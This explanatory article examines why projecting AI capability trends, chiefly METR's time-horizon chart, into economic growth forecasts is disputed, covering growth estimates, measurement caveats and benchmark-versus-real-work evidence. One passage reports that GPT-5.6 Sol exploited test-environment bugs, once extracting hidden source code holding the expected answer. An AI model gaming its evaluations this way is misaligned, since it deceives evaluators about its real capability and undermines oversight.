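# Why extrapolating past AI capability gains is contested as a basis for predicting economic impact

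## What is being forecast, and how an AI trend becomes an economic number

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly and fairly steadily on most of the tests researchers give them. Economists, AI companies and research groups use that record to estimate how much AI will add to production over the next decade or so, and their estimates differ widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. In a model from the research group Epoch AI, the world economy is growing by 30 percent a year by 2035. People who accept the same test results can hold either view, because predicting economic output from those results requires several further estimates.

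In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected fourteen estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. Twelve of them put AI's contribution below 3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and ten of those are at 1.5 points or less. The estimates above Acemoglu's include 0.15 points from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania; 0.2 from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of Europe; 0.25 to 1.3 from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, depending on the study and scenario; and 1.5 from the bank Goldman Sachs. The other two of the fourteen are 18 and 30 percent, so none falls between 3 and 18. Later work has begun to fill that gap. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, a 2026 paper infers from AI companies' investment plans that average growth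 is expected to rise from 2 to 7 percent.

Even the low figures are significant. Output per worker-hour in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the OECD report quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). The OECD's best case would add 1.3 percentage points a year, about twice that rate. In a US economy of $32 trillion, that would be $416 billion in the first year.

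### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists usually use it to measure technical progress. A rise in TFP normally produces a larger rise in labour productivity, because firms respond to better technology by investing in more equipment. In Cunningham's summary, for instance, the OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

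Comparisons of forecasts often mix these measures. Acemoglu's 0.07 is for TFP and Goldman Sachs's 1.5 is for labour productivity, so the two forecasts are somewhat closer than they look. Cunningham's table lists the Bank for International Settlements at 2.5 points, which is a GDP figure; the bank's economists assumed a productivity gain of 1.5. The table's entries at 18 and 30 percent are total growth rates, while the others are additions to the growth that would have happened anyway. Mixing time periods distorts comparisons even more. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu and the economist Anton Korinek, but that ratio compares Acemoglu's gain over ten years (0.71 percent) with Korinek's growth in a single year (18 percent). The difference between their annual figures is about 250-fold.

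### Who expects double-digit growth

Most of the high forecasts come from people who build AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*).

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given several figures for economic growth with AI. In a 2024 essay, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, he called 20 percent annual growth in developing countries "a dream scenario" and perhaps a goal to aim for. At Davos in January 2026, he thought growth of 5 to 10 percent was possible alongside 10 percent unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril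 of AI* cites a range of 10 to 20 percent sustained growth from an essay Amodei published the same month. His underlying argument has changed less than his figures. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes the central passage, in which Amodei sees "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the swings of public mood.

The most specific and most recent claim comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026), Clark acknowledged that the number "sounds very outlandish" but defended it by extrapolation, saying "it's implicated by the technology continuing to get better".

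Reuters described the $44 trillion as the forecast of an internal company model. Anthropic had published a matching figure a month earlier, but as a scenario rather than a forecast. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model for Anthropic's research institute that turns assumptions about AI into paths for GDP, and ran it on three sets of assumptions. In the paper's public companion, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, US GDP in 2030 is $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. The researchers write that the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. Some economists who reviewed a draft felt that the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

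Clark's argument also relies on a different mechanism from the model's. In the written text of his lecture, Clark (2026, *Import AI 477*) argues that ideas have become harder to find for half a century and that AI systems that do research will reverse this. In the model, faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under one percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The $44 trillion comes almost entirely from automating office and professional work. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Still, being convinced by Clark's account of science is not a reason to believe the $44 trillion figure.

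Epoch AI's 30 percent figure should also be treated with caution. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, lead author of GATE, the model behind the figure, as saying "i don't personally predict" such growth in the US over the next ten years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls the model's growth path in its first years far too aggressive to be plausible.

### What the growth rates would mean

An economy that grows at a rate *g* for *T* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*T* times its original size. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives roughly the number of years it takes to double, though this shortcut is slightly less accurate at high rates. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 percent a year multiplies it by ten over the same period, so a rate three and a half times as high produces nine times the increase in income.

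The table applies this to some of the published figures, holding each rate constant for ten years. Where a forecast is given as an addition to growth, the table adds it to a baseline of 2 percent, which the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports as the typical medium-run forecast for the US. The table also treats extra productivity as extra output.

| Forecast | Annual figure | Size of the economy after ten years (today = 1) |
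|---|---|---|
| Baseline without an AI effect | 2% | 1.22 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | +0.07 points | 1.23 |
| OECD, 2025 (US and UK) | +0.4 to +1.3 points | 1.27 to 1.38 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | +1.5 points | 1.41 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% (reached in 2030) | 4.0 |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18% | 5.2 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30% | 13.8 |

The difference between the first two rows is smaller than the revisions to national statistics, so nobody could detect it in those statistics. The growth rates in the bottom rows have no precedent. GATE puts the peak growth rates of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century at around 12 percent, and those countries were catching up with richer ones. Harford (2025) writes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that at 20 percent growth, children would grow up to be about 500 times richer than their parents.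 Exact compounding over thirty years gives a factor of 237, which hardly weakens the point. Harford's figure is higher because he rounds up to three doublings a decade.

Extending the past trend in income gives a different forecast from extending the trend in AI capabilities. GDP per head in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900 and shows no sign of speeding up, as Tom Davidson noted in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Electricity and computers arrived during that period without changing the growth rate much. Davidson nonetheless concluded that this record gives no good reason to rule out growth above 30 percent a year, because it includes no technology that could replace human workers generally. Forecasters who extrapolate therefore have to choose which trend to extend, and regularity alone does not justify choosing the AI trend, because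 the income trend is regular too.

### The chain from a test score to a growth rate

A system's *capability* is what it can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Getting from capability to GDP takes six steps. Forecasters do not always state every step, but they still make an assumption about any step they leave out.

1. Fit a trend to past capability. The data are usually scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.
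2. Extend the trend beyond the period of the data. This is the *extrapolation* proper.
3. Translate test performance into real work. Economists estimate *exposure*: the share of work tasks, usually weighted by wages, that AI could do or speed up.
4. Turn exposure into cost savings, by asking how much cheaper or faster each of those tasks becomes.
5. Estimate uptake. *Adoption* is the share of people or firms that use AI, and says nothing by itself about how much they use it.
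6. Allow for the rest of the economy, including the tasks that AI leaves as slow as before, the workers who have to change jobs and the equipment that firms have to buy.

An error at any step affects the result, and errors in the middle steps compound because those steps are multiplied together. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek gave a simple version of the calculation in 2023, which Cunningham quotes. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work accounts for 60 percent of the economy's value, then output rises by 18 percent, or about 1.7 percent a year over a decade. If AI instead reaches only half of that work, and raises productivity there by 15 percent, output rises by 4.5 percent, or about 0.4 percent a year. Halving these two assumptions is enough to move the forecast from Goldman Sachs's figure to the OECD's low case, and neither change is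 outlandish.

Errors in the first two steps grow with the length of the forecast. A quantity that doubles every six months grows 64-fold in three years, but if the true doubling time is nine months, it grows only 16-fold. The later steps determine how much of this fourfold error reaches the GDP forecast, and they may shrink it a good deal.

The steps also affect one another. One argument, set out in AI Frontiers, is that AI could speed its own adoption by automating the paperwork of compliance and regulatory approval, which electricity could not do. If that is right, a forecaster who underestimates AI's capability will also underestimate its adoption, and the two errors will add to each other.

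Three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues show how much of the spread in published forecasts such inputs can produce. The scenarios use the same equations but differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how large the gain per task is, how often AI replaces a worker rather than assisting one, and how hard it is for displaced workers to move. GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than in a world without AI, depending on the scenario. Korinek and colleagues place the first result close to Acemoglu's estimate and compare the last with the literature on explosive growth.

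AI researchers expect a long delay between AI capability and its economic use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are now dated, and the wording of such questions can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, but that is too little to explain a gap of 69 years.

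### Extending the rate of improvement, or the present list of abilities

The word "extrapolation" is used for two quite different procedures. Amodei, Clark and the GATE model extend AI's past rate of improvement, so they project much better AI in 2030. Acemoglu and most academic economists instead take what AI can do at the time of writing and estimate what happens as firms gradually put it to use. Cunningham (2025) complains in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that Acemoglu's forecast and a higher one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel both "effectively assume that AI will not get any better".

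Critics of extending the rate say that the trend may bend, and that the forecaster has measured only the first of the six steps and guessed the rest. Acemoglu (2024) wrote of the Goldman Sachs and McKinsey forecasts, which are mild beside Amodei's, that "neither economic theory nor the data" supported such exuberance. Critics of extending the list say that it goes out of date. Acemoglu's measure of exposure dates from 2023, and in October 2026 Clark told the IMF about AI systems that supplied the core insights for longstanding problems in mathematics and operated laboratory equipment remotely. The fixed list has the advantage that a forecaster can measure most of what goes into it.

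Some forecasts fall between the low and high groups. The Penn Wharton model assumes that savings on labour costs will rise from about 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, but still forecasts only 0.15 points a year. The OECD's most favourable scenario assumes more capable AI and adoption as fast as that of mobile phones, and forecasts 1.3 points. Assuming better AI is therefore not enough by itself to move a forecast from the low group to the high one. AI Frontiers attributes the remaining gap to disagreements about whether AI will master work that depends heavily on context, whether institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate invention.

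## Fitting a trend to AI capability and projecting it forward

To extend AI's past rate of improvement, a forecaster needs a measure of capability that can keep rising for years. Most benchmark scores cannot, because they stop at 100 percent, and AI systems now approach that ceiling quickly. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best system scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics, the best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised Tier 4 in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes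 between strong systems.

These jumps are evidence of fast progress, but they don't supply a rate that anyone could extend past 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* started low partly because its makers filtered out questions that the best language models of the time could answer. Kwa and most of the co-authors work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They proposed a measure without a ceiling, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Most arguments about extrapolating AI capability now refer to METR's chart of time horizons.

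### The case for extending the line

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made the case for extrapolation in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, an essay he published on his own website in September 2025. He compared discussion of AI to the first weeks of Covid-19, when commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even though case numbers were growing exponentially. He argued that people see current AI systems make mistakes and conclude that AI will never do the task or that progress has stalled. Extending METR's trend, he predicted that AI systems would handle full eight-hour days of work on their own by mid-2026.

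This argument is persuasive mainly because the record is long. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, has a time horizon of about 110 minutes. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, and a single straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the growth well. With a trend this long, even large measurement errors shift the forecast only modestly. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would slip by a little under two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings at seven months each.

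The inputs to AI have grown steadily too. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in leading training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls by a roughly constant percentage for every tenfold increase in computing power, a pattern researchers call a *scaling law*. Companies order chips and start building data centres years in advance, so forecasters can partly predict how much computing power will be available over the next few years.

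Doubters have repeatedly had to revise their predictions, and even people who extrapolated the trend have predicted too little progress. On 14 January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had since measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

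### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues went through five steps.

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds (which of four files is a shell script?). One of 56 minutes asks for a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of eight hours asks for a much faster version of a tool that tests trading strategies. Every task has automatic scoring.
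2. They timed people. Professionals with about five years of experience on average made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the length.
3. They ran each AI system about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each system, they fitted a curve of success against task length.
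5. They plotted the systems' horizons against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic function, which falls smoothly from near one to near zero as tasks get longer. If *t* is the length of the task, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as *t* increases. The fitting procedure picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

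In the 2025 data, the horizon at 80 percent success was four to six times shorter than at 50 percent. A ratio of five corresponds to a slope *β* of about 0.86. A system with that slope and a two-hour horizon at 50 percent success completes about 36 percent of four-hour tasks and 12 percent of twenty-hour tasks. It fails about one in eight twelve-minute tasks.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human. AI systems usually finish them several times faster. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

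### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon had almost the same doubling time, 204 days. They were more confident in the slope than in any single system's horizon, because if the tasks are easy for AI, every system's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor and the slope hardly changes.

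METR also saw signs of a speed-up, with a doubling time of 143 days when it fitted the trend to 2024 models alone. It enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026, and the commentary *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. The time horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and more than tenfold if it doubles every 3.5 months.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the newest systems, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

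### From one measurement to a date

A common target for these projections is a time horizon of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of 167 hours to the current horizon. For a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the ratio is 34.7, or 5.1 doublings. That takes 36 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 20 months if each takes four.

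| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min (bottom of interval) | 6.5 | 46 months (September 2029) | 26 months (January 2028) |
| 4 h 49 min (central estimate) | 5.1 | 36 months (November 2028) | 20 months (August 2027) |
| 20 h 25 min (top of interval) | 3.0 | 21 months (August 2027) | 12 months (November 2026) |

At the slower pace, the uncertainty about this one system moves the date ten months later or fifteen months earlier. The choice between the two doubling times moves it by another fifteen months. A forecaster who doesn't know which row or column is right has a range of almost three years, even assuming the trend lasts.

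The table starts from the newest system at the time, whereas Kwa and colleagues extended the fitted line, which reached 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that line, as was o3, so starting from Claude Opus 4.5 gives earlier dates. Starting from the line makes more sense if a strong new system's result is partly luck, but the line is too low a starting point if progress has sped up.

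The newest measurement narrows the disagreement. Only two doublings remain between a 40-hour working week and 160 hours, which would take about seven months at the recent pace and fourteen at the old one.

### Few long tasks, and many ways to draw the curve

Measured horizons became much less certain in 2026 because AI systems were becoming too capable for the test. METR wrote in a note on its methods that the enlarged set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, but the time a person would need to complete them is itself an estimate.

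Near the end of the range, the horizon depends on how the analyst fits the curve. In March 2026, METR fixed a penalty term that had made the curves too shallow, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. Other defensible curves would lower them by up to 35 percent. When METR replaced every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the system's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the same system's horizon by 40 percent.

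Evaluators must also judge how to treat runs in which a model cheats. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any earlier public model, in one case extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs.

METR's main reply is that these problems affect the level of the horizon far more than its growth. The arithmetic supports this for errors that affect all systems alike. Cutting every horizon by 40 percent leaves the growth rate unchanged and sets the trend back by only 0.7 of a doubling, or five months on the slower schedule. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, also supports the reply. It carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation and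 found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variant, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend. One of the METR paper's main authors, listing its caveats, credits a colleague at METR, Tom Cunningham, with the point that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so consistently misjudging their length would distort the apparent speed-up. Going from o3's 110 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes 2.7 doublings in about ten months, or roughly 3.7 months each. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 6 hours and o3's was right, the doubling time becomes nearly six months, and most of the acceleration disappears. The same error would barely change the doubling time measured over the whole period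 since 2019. The seven-month trend is therefore much better supported than the four-month one, even though the four-month one describes recent systems better.

A related criticism is that equal steps on METR's time scale don't always represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that 30-minute tasks are almost as easy for AI as 2-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises nearly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. Some of the fast growth in horizons in 2024 may come from systems crossing this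 easier range, but that can't explain the fast growth since o3, which was already past the 30-minute mark.

### Other kinds of work have other horizons

METR's trend line covers software and research tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied a version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and visual computer use, where the AI has to read a screen and click in the right place. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, in part because the systems perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

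METR replies that capability in other fields is also growing exponentially, from a lower starting point. If so, the gap can be expressed as a delay. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, visual computer use would be three to four years behind software. That delay would matter more to a business than to a ten-year growth forecast. The conversion fails if the lagging field also grows more slowly, and growth rates differ even within software. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source programs, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, half that of their own tasks over the same period.

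The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering, 167 to 164. A single trend line for the frontier hides the fact that different systems lead in different kinds of work.

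Work that needs judgement may be the most important exception. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included a task in which AI systems designed new tests for AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The likely reason is that companies train these systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as it could for all of METR's original tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) goes further and argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are many times shorter than METR's chart implies.

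### A line with no cause built into it

One weakness in Schrittwieser's comparison with Covid-19 is that epidemiologists knew why cases were doubling. Each infected person infected several others, which also meant that growth had to slow as fewer people remained to infect. METR's line plots horizons against release dates but doesn't explain why horizons should rise over time, so the line alone gives no indication of when growth will change.

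METR found that an exponential fits the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These are sound reasons not to fit an S-curve, but they don't show that any ceiling is far away, since the early part of an S-curve would produce the same data.

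Growth could also become faster than exponential. An AI system able to do everything a person can do would have no upper limit on task length, so the horizon would have to grow faster than any fixed doubling time allows before AI reached that point. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project includes a number for how much harder each doubling is than the last. The METR author notes that changing this number alone moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it.

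Knowing what caused the recent speed-up would help in judging whether it will last. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three accelerated at about the time that *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, appeared. Over the same few months, companies had begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. The fourth measure, from a benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate. This pattern fits a change of method that helped with some kinds of task. Such a change can produce a one-time gain, after which progress returns to its earlier rate, particularly if spending on reinforcement learning grew quickly only because it started from very little.

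AI systems that speed up AI research would have a more lasting effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic from November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. If that contribution grows with each new system, projections that assume a constant doubling time will be too low.

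### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Companies train language models in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Reinforcement learning and related methods then teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. The *loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures prediction error in pretraining. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the piece of text that came next.

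On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed the measure as a common yardstick for AI developers. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the loss, with a break between them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

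Scaling laws did not predict that OpenAI's curve would become steeper. Under them, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a similar percentage of the remaining loss. Steady growth in computing power should therefore bring smaller and smaller absolute reductions, and the curve should flatten.

The flat years are also a problem for extrapolating from loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Time horizons grew enormously over those years because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from the second stage of training. In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, as loss broke from its trend but the ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*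 (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and made the general point that loss forecasts how strong a model is after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Part of the break could be an artefact. OpenAI has said the set of test text is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is large.

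If the break is real, its cause matters more than its size. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep slope will end when that backlog runs out, and extending it would be a mistake. If instead AI systems are doing more and more of the research that improves pretraining, the slope could hold or steepen further. Both explanations fit the nine months of data since February, but they imply very different losses by the end of 2027.

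## Checking whether benchmark gains carry over to paid work

Even if a capability trend continues exactly as drawn, it predicts only future test results. To predict economic output, a forecaster also needs to know how much paid work an AI system can do at a given score. Some researchers have built tests from real office work and freelance commissions, and others have timed people working with and without AI. AI systems have improved quickly on the tests, while the measured savings in people's time have been smaller and much harder to estimate.

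### Why test scores run ahead of usefulness

Any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, so AI companies can train directly on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors concludes that METR could build automatically graded tasks that don't overestimate real performance at all only by making more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which is hard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) liken some of this to teaching a student to the SAT. They add that benchmark makers often calibrate their tests to show progress over earlier AI systems rather than to compare AI with people.

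Benchmarks leave out much of what makes work slow. METR's tasks are self-contained, so they don't require knowing a codebase's history or finding out what a client really wants. Most projects that take a person months involve other people, but none of METR's original tasks included interaction with a human. Automatic tests also cover only what their makers thought to check. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a finding that maintainers of real software projects would reject many of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

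Benchmarks also concentrate on a small part of the economy. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 39.7 percent of benchmarking effort goes to topics like mathematics and coding, while the related occupations make up 3.5 percent of US jobs.

### Office work judged by professionals

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) to test AI on tasks closer to ordinary professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or engineering design. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the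 same occupation compared AI products with the human one without knowing which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour on average.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 study, where experts rated 47.6 percent of its products as good as the human's or better. OpenAI's own models improved roughly in a straight line over time, from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o to 39.0 percent for GPT-5.

These are high scores on realistic work, but the instructions were unusually complete. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each task into the request, and in most jobs finding the context is part of the work. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other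 people.

### What checking costs

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. That ratio is almost useless for estimating productivity, because somebody has to find out whether the product is any good. Let *H* be the time a professional needs for the task, *M* the time the AI takes, *R* the time needed to review the result, and *w* the share of results that are good enough. If the professional tries the AI once and does the whole task by hand whenever the result is not good enough, the expected time is

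*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109 minutes. The top two rows of the table use Patwardhan and colleagues' figures. The other rows apply the same formula to higher success rates, assuming the AI takes 4.5 minutes, as GPT-5 did. In the last column, the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

| Share of results good enough | Minutes per task, trying once | Speed-up, trying once | Speed-up, trying until it works |
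|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 316 | 1.28 | 1.78 |
| 90% | 154 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 114 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A professional who used GPT-4o this way would have lost time. The method breaks even when *w* equals (*M* + *R*) / *H*, which is about 28 percent here. At 50 percent success, the rate that defines METR's headline time horizon, the method saves 22 percent of the working time. Even an AI system that never failed would speed up the work by a factor of only 3.6 if people still reviewed all its output, and making the AI ten times faster would hardly change that.

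The formula understates the savings from AI in some ways, because people usually repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, they get quicker at reviewing, and human work needs review as well. It also overstates the savings by assuming that a failure never costs more than redoing the task. Experts who reviewed the cases where GPT-5 lost to the human classed about 3 percent of them as catastrophic, meaning dangerously wrong or harmful in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. Most of the rest were usable or merely bad.

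A firm can avoid the cost of review by not checking the AI's work, but then any gain depends on the AI's reliability. The average GDPval task costs $361 in a professional's time. If each failure costs the firm *L* dollars, handing over such tasks unchecked saves money only if the failure rate is below 361 / *L*. If a mistake costs $18,000, the AI has to succeed at least 98 percent of the time. The METR author likewise writes that some tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more.

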